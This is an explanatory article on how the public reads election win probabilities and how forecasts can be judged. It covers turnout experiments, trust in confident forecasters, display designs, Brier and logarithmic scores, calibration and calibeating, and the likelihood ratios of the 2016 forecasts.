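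People voted less as the win probability moved away from 50 percent. Compared with even odds, an advantage of 20 points lowered voting by 3.4 percentage points and an advantage of 40 points lowered it by 6.9. The researchers detected no effect of the vote share. Since winning rather than losing was worth 4 dollars, a purely selfish player should have paid for a vote only if it had more than a 25 percent chance of deciding the round. Players did not calculate this way, and in a further test, telling them their group had 32 or 512 members made no difference. They seem to have considered whether either side could still win.

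The effect was about the same for the leading and trailing teams. So even if it also occurs in real elections, a lopsided forecast would hurt the favourite only if the favourite's supporters saw it more often or believed it more. Westwood and colleagues argue that this happened in 2016, because the websites that published win probabilities had left-leaning audiences.

Silver said the paper should not have been published, because its data showed that people were underconfident when they saw a win probability. Gelman replied that he could find no evidence of this in the paper. Silver was right about the underconfidence, since people who saw an 87 percent chance of winning put it at 70 percent. But the same people expected a landslide, and the political scientist Matt Grossmann suggested that turnout might depend on that impression. The paper did not test which of the two beliefs affects the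 decision to vote.

In four studies with 854 participants altogether, Urminsky found no significant effect of the format on whether people said they would vote. This result is inconclusive, because stated intentions may leave little room for an effect to show up. In the Pew experiment, about 93 percent of people said they would vote whatever forecast they saw. A co-author of the Pew paper replied to Urminsky that saying you will vote takes less effort than voting, which is why their game charged players money to vote.

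But results from such games depend heavily on their rules. Yang, Mortenson and colleagues (2024), in *In Dice We Trust*, ran a different voting game alongside a study of trust in forecasts, and players voted more as their candidate's chance of winning rose. In one version, about 9 percent of a candidate's supporters voted when that chance was 15 percent, 65 percent when it was 45 percent and 97 percent when it was 85 percent. Voting cost one coin and earned two extra coins only if the candidate won, so it paid off exactly when the chance was above 50 percent, as many players worked out. The researchers warn against applying their turnout results outside the experiment, and the same caution should apply to the earlier game.

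There is some evidence from real elections. Westwood and colleagues cite a study of French overseas territories, where turnout fell by 12 percentage points when people voted after exit polls were released. An exit poll nearly reveals the result, so a forecast should have a weaker effect. Westwood and colleagues also found that since 1952, Americans who expected one presidential candidate to "win by quite a bit" were about 2.5 percent less likely to vote than those who expected a close race. People who rarely vote may also pay less attention to campaigns, and the researchers could only partly adjust for such differences. In field experiments, telling people by phone that a race was close raised turnout, but telling them by postcard had no detectable effect.

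Gelman said he didn't know whether forecasts could swing an election. He distrusts claims that small interventions have large effects on behaviour, but in a close race a small effect would be enough. Nobody has yet run a field experiment in which some voters see a win probability, others see a vote share, and researchers then check who voted, though Westwood and colleagues recommend this kind of test.

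### The wrong side of maybe

The simplest way to judge a forecast after an election is to check whether the candidate it favoured won. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has run large forecasting tournaments, calls this habit the "wrong side of maybe". If a forecaster gives an event a 70 percent chance and it doesn't happen, people say the forecaster was wrong, even though the forecast included a 30 percent chance that it wouldn't.

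In a class for the website Edge (2015), Tetlock described how American officials estimated the chance that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Their estimates ranged from about 35 to 95 percent. Bin Laden was there. Grading the officials only by which side of 50 percent they chose would count 55 and 95 percent as equally right, but 45 percent as wrong.

Judging forecasts by whether their favourite won is especially unhelpful for ranking rival forecasts, because most of them usually favour the same candidate. In 2026 FiftyPlusOne, Silver Bulletin, Polymarket and Kalshi all favoured the Democrats to win the Senate, so all were equally "right". In 2016 FiveThirtyEight gave Trump a 28.6 percent chance and The Huffington Post gave him about 2 percent. Both were "wrong", although FiveThirtyEight's figure was about fourteen times as high. Silver's near-even final forecast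 in 2024 was "wrong" only because Harris won slightly more of his simulations than Trump did.

The wording of a forecast also affects how accurate people think it was. A 30 percent chance that Trump wins and a 70 percent chance that Trump loses are the same forecast. But *Framing effect in evaluation of others' predictions* reports seven experiments in which people tended to judge a prediction more accurate if its wording named the outcome that then occurred. They did so even when they had seen both versions and agreed that they were logically equivalent. A newspaper that reports the underdog's chance of winning may therefore seem more accurate after an upset than one that reports the favourite's, even if both used the same model.

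### Trusting the confident adviser

Readers also use a forecaster's confidence as a clue to how much the forecaster knows. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked college students to compare two fictional financial advisers who had estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. One adviser gave moderate probabilities that matched the results reasonably well, while the other gave probabilities that were more extreme than the results justified. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser.

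The students thought that the more extreme adviser knew more, and in the third experiment they also thought that this adviser had been on the right side more often. So the preference for confidence partly depends on the same habit of counting right and wrong calls. The preference is partly reasonable, because someone who knows more about a stock or a Senate race can justifiably give probabilities further from 50 percent. But an overconfident adviser can give the same probabilities, and readers can tell the two apart only by checking a record of results.

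Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, found that people do not dislike advice just for being uncertain. In 11 studies with 4,806 participants, people received advice about an uncertain event, made their own forecast and then rated the advice or chose between advisers. They rated advisers who said they were "not sure" below advisers who spoke with confidence. But they did not rate advisers lower for giving a range of outcomes or a numerical probability, or for saying that one event was more likely than another. According to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, the one exception was that people disliked it when a confident adviser added the word "probably".

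In later experiments, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) gave people an adviser's numerical estimate and let them choose between it and their own. In all but one study, people leaned more towards the adviser's estimate when it came with a confidence interval, a range meant to contain the true value.

The two sets of findings are compatible because Price and Stone varied the probabilities that advisers gave, while Gaertig and Simmons mostly varied how an adviser expressed uncertainty. Readers may well accept a forecaster's firm statement that a candidate has a 60 percent chance of winning. But if another forecaster says 90 percent just as firmly, Price and Stone's results suggest that many readers will prefer the second forecaster.

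Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that reflective thinkers, who tend to question their first reaction, saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. The difference disappeared when the situation itself was highly certain. Close elections are uncertain, so a moderately confident forecast may harm a forecaster's reputation less among reflective readers than among others.

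### Judging by the outcome

People judge decisions by their results too, even when luck played a large part. The standard demonstration is a set of experiments that the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey published in 1988. Students read about medical decisions and gambles, and about what the decision-maker knew at the time. They rated the thinking behind a decision as better when the decision happened to turn out well. The students who were asked whether the outcome should count said it should not, but it still influenced their ratings.

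*In Dice We Trust* shows something similar for election forecasts. Yang and colleagues recruited 498 people from swing states, and each took part in ten simulated 2028 presidential elections between a Democrat called Davis and a Republican called Roberts. Before each election, participants saw a realistic forecast page and decided whether to vote. Afterwards they saw the result, rated the forecast and chose which of several websites to use next time.

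For each participant, the favourite won eight of the ten elections and lost two. The favourites' average chance of winning was about 75 percent, so two upsets in ten is close to what a forecaster should expect. The researchers selected the simulations so that the electoral vote forecast missed by a similar amount whether or not the favourite won.

Participants still lost trust after upsets. In the largest experiment, when a page that displayed its forecast as dots had favoured the winner, participants were about 14 percentage points more likely to choose the same kind of page again. Favouring the winner raised the rating of a page that showed ranges by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. Participants were also more inclined to stay with a page that had predicted a win for their own candidate, though this effect was less consistent.

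Some loss of trust after an upset is reasonable, because a surprising result is at least slight evidence against the forecaster. But these participants were choosing between different displays of equally accurate forecasts, and 22 percent still mentioned accuracy when the researchers asked how they had chosen.

### Dots, ranges and falling balls

The main purpose of *In Dice We Trust* was to find out which display keeps readers' trust over many elections. Yang and colleagues compared four:

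- **Text:** a sentence such as "Davis wins 85 in 100 outcomes", with a likely range of electoral votes.
- **Dots:** one hundred dots, each a possible result, piled up along a scale of electoral votes.
- **Ranges:** shaded bars covering the electoral votes that each candidate would get in 95 percent of outcomes.
- **Falling balls:** an animation in which balls bounce down through rows of pegs and collect in piles, with more rows when the forecast is less certain.

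By the last of the ten elections, 44 percent of choices in the first experiment (300 people) were for text, 37 percent for dots and 18 percent for ranges. In the second (119 people), 66 percent were for dots and 34 percent for falling balls. In the third (79 people), 56 percent were for text and 44 percent for dots. Participants' trust ratings differed much less between displays, at around 5 out of 7.

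The researchers also tried two direct remedies. First, they exaggerated the uncertainty on purpose, because people often treat a likely win as certain. When the forecast appeared as text or dots, the page showed roughly double the model's standard deviation, which turns an 85 percent chance into about 69 percent, and a note told readers about the change. Second, after the election, they marked the actual result on the original forecast so that people could see it had been among the possibilities. Neither remedy had much effect on trust, and the second may sometimes have reminded people of what they saw as a mistake.

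The first remedy is also hard to reconcile with the Pew experiment, where people who were shown an 87 percent chance already estimated it at 70 percent. People may understate a chance when asked for a number and still act as though the favourite were certain to win. If so, a display that corrects their behaviour could make their stated estimates less accurate.

Yang, Cai and colleagues ran an earlier experiment, reported in *Swaying the Public*, during the 2022 campaigns for governor. They built a website that forecast the results and recruited 1,327 people in 15 states. Of these, 1,020 viewed a forecast for their own state before the election and 884 returned after it. The site assigned each person to one of four displays: a single set of dots, separate dots for each candidate, ranges or falling balls. Ranges had the strongest effects on emotions and trust before the election, but the single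 set of dots gained the most trust afterwards. Seeing the forecasts slightly raised people's stated intention to take part in elections. This is, if anything, the opposite of what the turnout critics feared, but intentions are weak evidence of whether people vote.

Both displays that stood out also widened the gaps in emotion and trust between supporters of the two parties, especially when the forecast favoured a Republican. In interviews held beforehand, 12 of 13 people mistook parts of a display, such as a dot, for a vote, a district or a poll. The researchers added labels to explain these parts but declined to recommend any display, because a design that stirs up one party's voters could affect an election.

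These experiments measured which forecasts people trust, but not whether people trust the better ones. Yang and colleagues deliberately kept the quality of their 2028 forecasts constant, so their results cannot show whether dots or text help readers tell a good forecaster from a bad one.

### Should forecasters publish win probabilities?

Natalie Jackson ran The Huffington Post's forecast in 2016. It gave Clinton an 84 percent chance at the start of October and 98 percent on Election Day. In a 2020 article for the Center for Politics, Jackson concluded that marketing such probabilities to the general public is "at best a disservice to the audience".

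Jackson first argues that no one knows how much uncertainty to put into the model. Jackson had based the model's uncertainty mainly on the time left until the election and had resisted adding sources of error that seemed subjective. As the election approached, the model's uncertainty shrank and Clinton's chance of winning rose, even though some polls showed the race tightening. The win probability is very sensitive to the amount of uncertainty in the model. If a model gives a candidate a 98 percent chance, doubling its standard deviation lowers the chance to about 85 percent without changing the expected vote.

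The second concern is that the public can't interpret the result. Jackson had tried to explain the model and guessed that most readers closed the page when they reached the word "Bayesian", which refers to the kind of statistics the model used. Jackson also worried that forecasts had affected turnout, because about 80,000 votes in three states decided the election, but doubted that they had shifted many votes.

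Bill Scher, writing in Washington Monthly in September 2024, argued that readers would do better with a plain average of the polls. Silver's model then gave Trump a 61 percent chance of winning, while most others put Harris's chances in the mid-50s. Scher took all of these forecasts to mean that the race was close and could go either way, which the polls already showed. He also compared Silver's past forecasts with the RealClearPolitics polling averages. The averages came closer to the national popular vote in 2008, 2016 and 2020, and Silver came closer in 2012. This comparison tests the model's expected vote, which should be similar to a poll average because the model is built on polls, but it doesn't test the model's probabilities.

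Modellers defend win probabilities because a lead means little without an estimate of the likely error, and a win probability combines the two. Silver, quoted by Scher, describes it as "an expression of uncertainty". A candidate with a 15 percent chance should win about one such election in every six or seven.

Readers who see only a poll average have to estimate each candidate's chance of winning themselves, and Urminsky's experiments show that they do it badly. People who saw Clinton's expected vote share put her chance at 59 percent, when the model's estimate was 74 percent. Urminsky replied to the turnout critics that, if the aim is accurate beliefs, publishing margins alone also misleads people, in the opposite direction from publishing probabilities. Westwood and colleagues, who are among those critics, acknowledge that models have advantages over older coverage, in which news outlets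 could seize on one unusual poll or speculate about a candidate's "paths to victory".

Even if modellers stopped publishing win probabilities, prediction markets would still produce them as prices. Those prices might be less accurate, though, because traders rely on the models. On election night in 2018, FiveThirtyEight's live forecast handled partial vote counts badly and briefly gave the Republicans a 60 percent chance of keeping the House. The price of a Republican win on the exchange PredictIt then rose above 50 percent too.

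After 2016, Gelman and the political scientist Julia Azari recommended reporting the expected vote with a margin of error instead of a win probability. The Economist later published both figures from the 2020 and 2024 models that Gelman helped build. Publishing both seems the better compromise. In the Pew experiment, 2.1 percent of people who saw both figures copied the win probability as a vote share, compared with 8.6 percent of those who saw the probability alone. However, people who saw both estimated the candidate's chance of winning slightly less accurately, because their estimates stayed closer to the vote share.

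Forecasters could also state the polling error they assume. If The Huffington Post had printed that figure beside its 98 percent, most readers would probably have ignored it, as people in the Pew experiment ignored the margin of error. But a journalist choosing between 98 percent and FiveThirtyEight's 71 percent could have compared that figure with the polling errors in earlier elections.

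## What makes a probability forecast good

Once the votes are counted, anyone can compare forecasts with a scoring rule, a formula that turns a forecast probability and the actual outcome into a number. Anyone can then rank forecasters by their average score over many races. Meteorologists developed much of the method because they forecast rain every day and had argued for decades about how to identify good forecasters.

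### The Brier and logarithmic scores

The best-known rule goes back to Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, a three-page paper from the US Weather Bureau. For an event that either happens or doesn't, the Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (q − y)²

Here q is the stated probability, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The main alternative, the logarithmic score, uses only the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

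Logarithmic score = −ln(probability given to the actual outcome)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Lower is better on both scores. The table shows the scores for giving the favourite various chances of winning.

| Favourite's stated chance | Brier, favourite wins | Brier, favourite loses | Logarithmic, favourite wins | Logarithmic, favourite loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
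| 70 percent | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 1.20 |
| 85 percent | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.16 | 1.90 |
| 99 percent | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |

A 50 percent forecast always has a Brier score of 0.25, because 0.5 is equally far from 0 and 1. Silver's near-even forecast for 2024 scored 0.25 when Trump won and would have scored the same if Harris had won.

A forecaster who gives the favourite a 70 percent chance gets a Brier score 0.16 better than someone who always says 50 percent if the favourite wins, and 0.24 worse if the favourite loses. Over many such races, the 70 percent forecaster scores better only if favourites win more than 60 percent of the time. A forecaster who says 99 percent scores better than the 50 percent forecaster only if favourites win more than 74.5 percent of the time.

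The two scores differ most for extreme forecasts. The worst possible Brier score is 1, but the logarithmic score has no upper limit, and a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that happens gets an infinite penalty. FiveThirtyEight's 28.6 percent for Trump in 2016 has a Brier score of 0.51 and a logarithmic score of 1.25, while The Huffington Post's 2 percent has scores of 0.96 and 3.91. The logarithmic scores differ by 2.66, which is the logarithm of the two forecasts' likelihood ratio of about 14.

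Published scores follow different conventions. Brier added up the squared errors for every possible outcome, including "no rain", so the original score runs from 0 to 2 and is twice the one used here. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2023) subtracts the squared error from 1, so higher scores are better.

### Why the Brier score encourages honesty

Brier worried that forecasters would game their scores. A badly designed score can reward forecasters for publishing a probability other than the one they believe. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can't improve their expected score by stating anything other than what they believe, and strictly proper if doing so always makes their expected score worse.

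The proof that the Brier score is strictly proper takes a few lines. Suppose the true chance is p and the forecaster states q. With probability p the event happens and the score is (1 − q)². With probability 1 − p it doesn't, and the score is q². The average is therefore

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The forecaster has no control over p(1 − p), which depends only on how uncertain the event is. The other term, (q − p)², is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. Stating q when the true probability is p therefore adds an average penalty of (q − p)². If the true chance is 70 percent, the expected score is 0.21 for a forecast of 70 percent and 0.0225 higher for a forecast of 85 percent.

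The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. Its average is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q), which is lowest when p/q = (1 − p)/(1 − q), and this is true only when q = p.

Squaring the error may look like an unnecessary complication. If a forecaster says 70 percent and the favourite wins, it seems natural to say that the forecast was off by 30 points and to average such errors. But this measure, called absolute error, is improper. Its average is

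p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = p + (1 − 2p)q

When p is above one half, 1 − 2p is negative, so every increase in q lowers the average error. A forecaster therefore does best by giving any favourite, however slight, a 100 percent chance. The next table shows the average scores when the true chance is 70 percent.

| Stated chance | Average absolute error | Average Brier score | Average logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
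| 50 percent | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 70 percent | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 85 percent | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.68 |
| 99 percent | 0.30 | 0.29 | 1.39 |
| 100 percent | 0.30 | 0.30 | infinite |

The difference comes from how adding one more point to the stated chance affects the forecaster's score. Under absolute error, the extra point helps as much when the favourite wins as it hurts when the favourite loses. Since a favourite wins more often than not, adding a point always improves the expected score. Under the Brier score, the extra point helps less and hurts more as the forecast approaches 100 percent, and the two effects balance on average exactly when the forecast equals the true chance.

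Choe and Ramdas point out that counting how often a forecaster's favourite won is a proper scoring rule, but not a strictly proper one. A forecaster who believes a candidate has a 70 percent chance of winning can't expect a better score by reporting a different number, but would score just as well by reporting 51 or 99 percent.

A proper score encourages honesty only if forecasters care about their average score. Suppose ten forecasters all believe that a favourite has a 70 percent chance of winning, and newspapers will report only who scored best. If one says 99 percent and the rest honestly say 70, the one who exaggerated can expect to come first alone 70 percent of the time, while the others can at best tie for first. Public attention after a single big election works somewhat like this.

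Some forecasting platforms use proper scores. Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025). The paper also describes a kind of prediction market, proposed by the economist Robin Hanson, in which anyone can replace the market's current forecast with their own. Once the outcome is known, each trader is paid the amount by which their forecast improved the score, or pays the amount by which it worsened the score. A trader who wants to make money should therefore enter the probability they actually believe.

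### Calibration and resolution

A forecaster can be calibrated and still be of little use. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) gives the example of a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster says 100 percent before each wet day and 0 percent before each dry day. Another says 50 percent every day. Both are calibrated, because it rains on all of the days given 100 percent, none of the days given 0 percent, and half of the days given 50 percent. But only the first forecaster can tell people when to take an umbrella.

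The difference is resolution, the degree to which a forecaster's probabilities separate events that happen from events that don't. To measure it, sort the days into bins, with one bin for each probability that the forecaster used. Then compare the bins with the weather:

- Calibration error is the squared gap between a bin's stated probability and how often it actually rained on the days in that bin, averaged over all days.
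- Resolution is the squared gap between how often it rained in a bin and how often it rained overall, averaged in the same way.

If it rained on a proportion r of all days, the Brier score breaks down exactly as follows:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + r(1 − r)

The last term measures how uncertain the weather was and is the same for every forecaster. Foster and Hart subtract resolution from it to get a "refinement score", r(1 − r) − resolution, which measures how mixed the outcomes are within the bins. The table adds another of their examples, a forecaster who says 75 percent before wet days and 25 percent before dry ones.

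| Forecast before wet and dry days | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 0 percent | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 50 and 50 percent | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 75 and 25 percent | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |

A forecaster who says 75% before every wet day and 25% before every dry day is badly calibrated, because it always rains after the first forecast and never after the second. But this forecaster always knows which days will be wet, and so has a far better Brier score than a calibrated forecaster who says 50% every day.

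Brier published a milder case, a series of 85 real rain forecasts. It rained only half the time when the forecaster put the chance at 80 percent or more, and 7 percent of the time when the forecaster put it below 20 percent. The forecasts separated wet periods from dry ones, but the percentages were much too high, and anyone who had seen the record could have adjusted them.

Political experts have done worse, according to Tetlock's findings on ten-year forecasts made between 1985 and 2005, quoted in *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011). Optimists gave a 65 percent probability to rosy scenarios that came true 15 percent of the time, and pessimists gave 70 percent to bleak ones that came true 12 percent of the time. The optimists' calibration error on those forecasts was (0.65 − 0.15)², or 0.25, which alone equals the entire Brier score of someone who forecasts 50 percent for every event.

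Because of the uncertainty term, a Brier score means little unless you know which races it covers. A forecaster who includes hundreds of safe House seats will have a lower average than one who covers only the closest Senate races, even if the second knows more. For this reason, Gneiting and Raftery advise in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2005) that scores be compared directly only when they cover the same events. Missing forecasts cause a similar problem. *How time and pollster history affect U.S. election forecasts* (2024) gives each party a 50 percent chance in states without enough polls and includes those states in the average. Each of those states adds 0.25 to the total, although many may have been easy to call without a poll.

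To allow for difficulty, analysts often use a skill score, which measures the improvement over a simple reference forecast:

Brier skill score = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score ÷ reference Brier score)

A perfect forecaster gets a skill score of 1, and one who does no better than the reference gets 0. In Brier's example, ten forecasts have an average score of 0.095 on the scale used here. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so someone who said 30 percent every time would have scored 0.21. The skill score is 0.55 against that reference and 0.62 against someone who always said 50 percent. In elections, a reference of 50 percent makes almost anyone look skilled, because most seats are safe. Skill scores are also generally improper, as Gneiting and Raftery note, which means a forecaster can sometimes expect a better score by misstating a probability. For the Brier skill score, that advantage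 becomes negligible over many independent forecasts.

### Calibration without knowledge

A forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can still be calibrated, whatever the weather does. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) proves this by treating forecasting as a game against an opponent who chooses the weather to make the forecaster fail.

If a forecaster follows a fixed rule, an adversary who knows the rule and controls the weather can work out each forecast in advance, make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50 percent, and keep it dry otherwise. Every stated probability then misses the actual frequency by at least 50 points. To avoid this, the forecaster has to choose each forecast partly at random, so that the adversary can't know it in advance.

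Foster and Vohra later gave a shorter proof that such a random method exists. Suppose the forecaster uses only multiples of 10 percent, and suppose for the moment that Nature must announce its plan first, including the odds of any random choices. The forecaster can then calculate the chance of rain each day and round it to the nearest 10 percent. When the forecast is 30 percent, the real chance is between 25 and 35 percent, so over a long period it will rain on roughly 30 percent of those days.

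The forecaster therefore has a nearly calibrated reply to any plan that Nature could announce. The last step uses the minimax theorem, which implies that going second gives no advantage in a game where one side's gain is the other's loss and both can choose at random. So a single random method must work against every plan, even if Nature announces nothing. The forecaster can get as close to perfect calibration as desired by using finer percentages and a longer record. The method needs only the past forecasts and outcomes.

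Stricter checks don't solve the problem. A tester could check whether the forecasts also match the frequencies on even-numbered days, or on days that follow rain. But Foster and Vohra describe a result by Alvaro Sandroni that for every test that reaches a verdict after a fixed number of days and rarely fails a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, there is a method that lets an ignorant forecaster almost always pass.

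Presidential elections are too rare for anyone to use these methods on them, but there is a much simpler way to be calibrated without knowing anything about a race. Someone who picks one of the two candidates at random in every race and gives that candidate a 50 percent chance will be calibrated in the long run, without reading any polls. So when a forecaster advertises that 70 percent favourites won about 70 percent of the time, it helps to know how often the forecaster said 70 rather than 50 or 95, and about which races.

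A proper score exposes this kind of ignorance when someone better informed forecasts the same events, because the ignorant forecaster has no resolution. However, Foster and Vohra warn that proper scores can compare two forecasters but cannot validate one alone. What counts as a good score depends on the true chances of the events, which nobody knows. An average Brier score of 0.21 is the best anyone can expect if every favourite really has a 70 percent chance, but it is poor if the events were easy to predict.

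### What calibeating adds

Calibration is still worth having, and a forecaster would like to gain it without losing expertise. This is easy once the outcomes are known. If it rained on 40 percent of the days when someone forecast a 70 percent chance, changing every 70 to 40 removes the calibration error and leaves the bins unchanged. But nobody knew those outcomes when the forecasts were made.

Foster and Hart prove that a simple method achieves the same improvement as the forecasts come in. Each time the original forecaster says 70 percent, the method replaces that number with the proportion of earlier "70 percent" days on which it rained. In the long run, the replacement forecasts beat the original Brier score by at least the original calibration error, so Foster and Hart call the method "calibeating". It works for any sequence of weather and forecasts. For the forecaster who says 75 percent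 before wet days and 25 percent before dry ones, it gives 100 and 0 percent once each number has appeared once.

The replacement forecasts may not be calibrated themselves, so someone could calibeat them in turn. Foster and Hart also give a randomized method that calibeats and is guaranteed to be calibrated, and they extend their results to beating several forecasters at once.

Someone who knows nothing about politics can correct percentages that are consistently too high or too low, given a long enough record of the forecaster's past forecasts and their results. But that person cannot tell a strong candidate from a weak one if the forecaster gave both the same percentage. Foster and Hart therefore see expertise in how a forecaster sorts the candidates, and they recommend testing it with the Brier score rather than calibration alone. For elections, the record may be too short to correct the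 percentages, since a forecaster may have said "70 percent" about only a handful of races.

### Scoring the whole forecast

All the scores so far measure only how well a forecast predicted the winner. Many election forecasters also publish a probability for each possible number of electoral votes, which these scores don't take into account.

*Accurate Prediction of Electoral Outcomes* (Madeka, 2017) uses a thought experiment about 2016 to illustrate what is lost when only the win probability is scored. Silver gave Clinton about a 70 percent chance, and Sam Wang of the Princeton Election Consortium gave her, by Madeka's account, more than 99.999 percent. If she had won a landslide of 489 or more electoral votes, Wang would have had the better Brier and logarithmic scores, even though Silver's forecast covered a much wider range of results and gave such a landslide more probability.

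Scoring the size of a win as well as the winner can reverse the ranking of two forecasters. Suppose a confident forecaster gives a Clinton landslide 0.1 percent, an ordinary Clinton win 99.9 percent and a Trump win essentially zero. A cautious forecaster gives them 5, 65 and 30 percent. If the landslide happens, a Brier score based only on who wins is 0 for the confident forecaster and 0.09 for the cautious one, where lower is better. Brier's original formula adds up the squared errors for all three outcomes, which gives 2.00 and 1.42, so the cautious forecaster does better.

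The winner-only score is right in this example, because the confident forecaster gave the actual winner a higher chance. But a landslide would have meant that the polls had missed by far more than that forecaster thought possible. That would be a reason to distrust the forecaster's 99.999 percent in the next election, and the winner-only score would not reflect it.

Adding up separate outcomes has a flaw of its own, because it ignores how far off a forecast was. In Madeka's example, a candidate wins 227 electoral votes. A forecaster who was certain of 226 gets the same score as one who was certain of 538. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, corrects this:

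CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

F(x) is the forecast probability that the result will be x or less, y is the actual result, and 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if the result was x or less and 0 otherwise. The formula adds up the Brier scores for a yes-or-no question at every possible value ("Will Clinton win 200 electoral votes or fewer?", "201 or fewer?" and so on). The score is strictly proper. For someone who predicts a single number with no uncertainty, it equals the absolute error, which is the distance between that number and the result. Absolute error is therefore a reasonable way to score a predicted margin, even though it is a bad way to score a probability.

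The CRPS can distinguish forecasters whom the Brier score on the winner cannot. Anna and Carlos, who both expect a tie but assume standard deviations of 1 and 4 points, each have a Brier score of 0.25 whoever wins. Their CRPS depends on the margin:

| Winner's actual margin | Anna's CRPS | Carlos's CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0.23 | 0.93 |
| 1 point | 0.60 | 1.03 |
| 3 points | 2.44 | 1.79 |
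| 6 points | 5.44 | 3.98 |

Anna does better if the margin is below about 1.8 points, and Carlos does better if it is larger. The logarithmic score can also evaluate a whole distribution, using the height of the forecast curve at the actual result. It penalizes overconfidence much more severely. If the margin is 6 points, Anna's penalty is 18.9 and Carlos's is 3.4.

Even a score for the whole distribution can miss whether a forecaster correctly judged how states' errors go together. If two forecasters publish the same distribution of margins for every state, scoring each state separately gives them identical averages, although one may have thought a sweep of the swing states likely and the other almost impossible. Waghmare and Ziegel describe a proper score designed to detect such differences, the variogram score. For each pair of places, it compares the actual gap between their results with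 the gap expected under the forecast.

Forecasts of rare events are even harder to judge. Waghmare and Ziegel cite a proof that, for any forecast distribution, another has almost the same expected score but quite different probabilities for the most extreme results. So we can't use these scores to determine whether a modeller was right to use fat tails.

Madeka complained after 2016 that few forecasters published their full distributions and even fewer archived them. Without those distributions, readers can score a forecast only on its predicted winner and perhaps its expected margin.

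### When proper scores disagree

A forecaster who always states the true probabilities has the best expected score under every proper scoring rule. Nobody forecasts elections that well, and different proper scoring rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that this can happen even with unlimited data.

Madeka gives an example in which an event has a 10 percent chance of happening each day. One forecaster always says 0 percent and another always says 25. Over 100 days, their errors add an average of 1 point to the first forecaster's total Brier score and 2.25 points to the second's, because 0 is closer to 10 than 25 is. But the first time the event happens, the forecaster who said 0 gets an infinite penalty under the logarithmic score. Saying 1 percent instead would make the penalty finite, but the Brier score would still favour that forecaster and the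 logarithmic score would still favour the one who says 25.

Which forecast is more useful depends on what people do with it. Suppose an underdog has a 10 percent chance of winning, and its victory would cost a company a million dollars. The expected loss is 100,000 dollars, so insurance against the loss is worth buying at a price of 50,000 dollars. The company will buy it if it believes the 25 percent forecast but not if it believes the 1 percent forecast. At a price of 200,000 dollars, the insurance isn't worth buying, and the 1 percent forecast leads to the right decision.

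In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2026) show more generally that, for any decision that depends on a forecast, the loss from choosing whatever looks best according to that forecast is a proper score. They also show that good calibration carries over from the Brier score to every other proper score with a limited range, which excludes the logarithmic score. Calibeating does not always carry over. In one of their examples, two forecasters are perfectly calibrated, and one calibeats the other under the Brier score but not under a different proper score, because the two scores give different rankings of how usefully the forecasters sorted the events.

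Anyone comparing election forecasters should choose the score before the votes come in, because afterwards each forecaster can look for a proper score that puts them first.

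## What one election result proves about a forecast

After an election, a reader can compare two forecasts of it by calculating the likelihood ratio, which is the probability one gave to the result divided by the probability the other gave. If one forecaster gave the eventual winner a 60 percent chance and another gave 20 percent, the result favours the first by 3 to 1.

How far the ratio should change someone's mind depends on what they believed before. By Bayes' theorem:

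Odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

Someone who thought the two forecasts equally likely to be right starts at even odds, so a ratio of 3 to 1 raises their confidence in the first forecast to 75 percent. Someone who gave the first forecast only a 10 percent chance of being right starts at odds of 1 to 9 and moves to 3 to 9, or 25 percent. Both calculations assume that one of the two forecasts is right. If both are bad, the ratio shows only which is the better of the two.

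### The final forecasts of 2016

Clinton won the popular vote in November 2016, but Trump won the Electoral College by 306 votes to 232. All the best-known forecasters had made Clinton the favourite, with very different degrees of confidence. Quanta Magazine's *Why (Almost) Everyone Was Wrong* (2016) reported on the day of the vote that Sam Wang's Princeton Election Consortium put her chance above 99 percent, while The New York Times and the betting sites had it at about 85. HuffPost, as The Huffington Post is also known, ran 10 million simulations, and Clinton won 98 percent of them. The political scientist Drew Linzer gave Trump about 12 percent, according to Votamatic's *The forecasts were wrong. Trump won. What happened?*

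| Forecaster | Trump's chance | Ratio in favour of FiveThirtyEight |
|---|---|---|
| FiveThirtyEight | 28.6 percent | – |
| The New York Times | 15 percent | 1.9 to 1 |
| Linzer | 12 percent | 2.4 to 1 |
| HuffPost | 2 percent | 14 to 1 |
| Princeton Election Consortium | about 1 percent | 29 to 1 |

These forecasters mostly expected the same result. FiveThirtyEight and the Princeton Election Consortium both had Clinton about 3 points ahead nationally, with 302 and 307 electoral votes respectively. According to Linzer, the best-guess map from every poll-based model was the same, with 323 votes for Clinton. The forecasters disagreed mainly about how far the polls could miss in the same direction everywhere.

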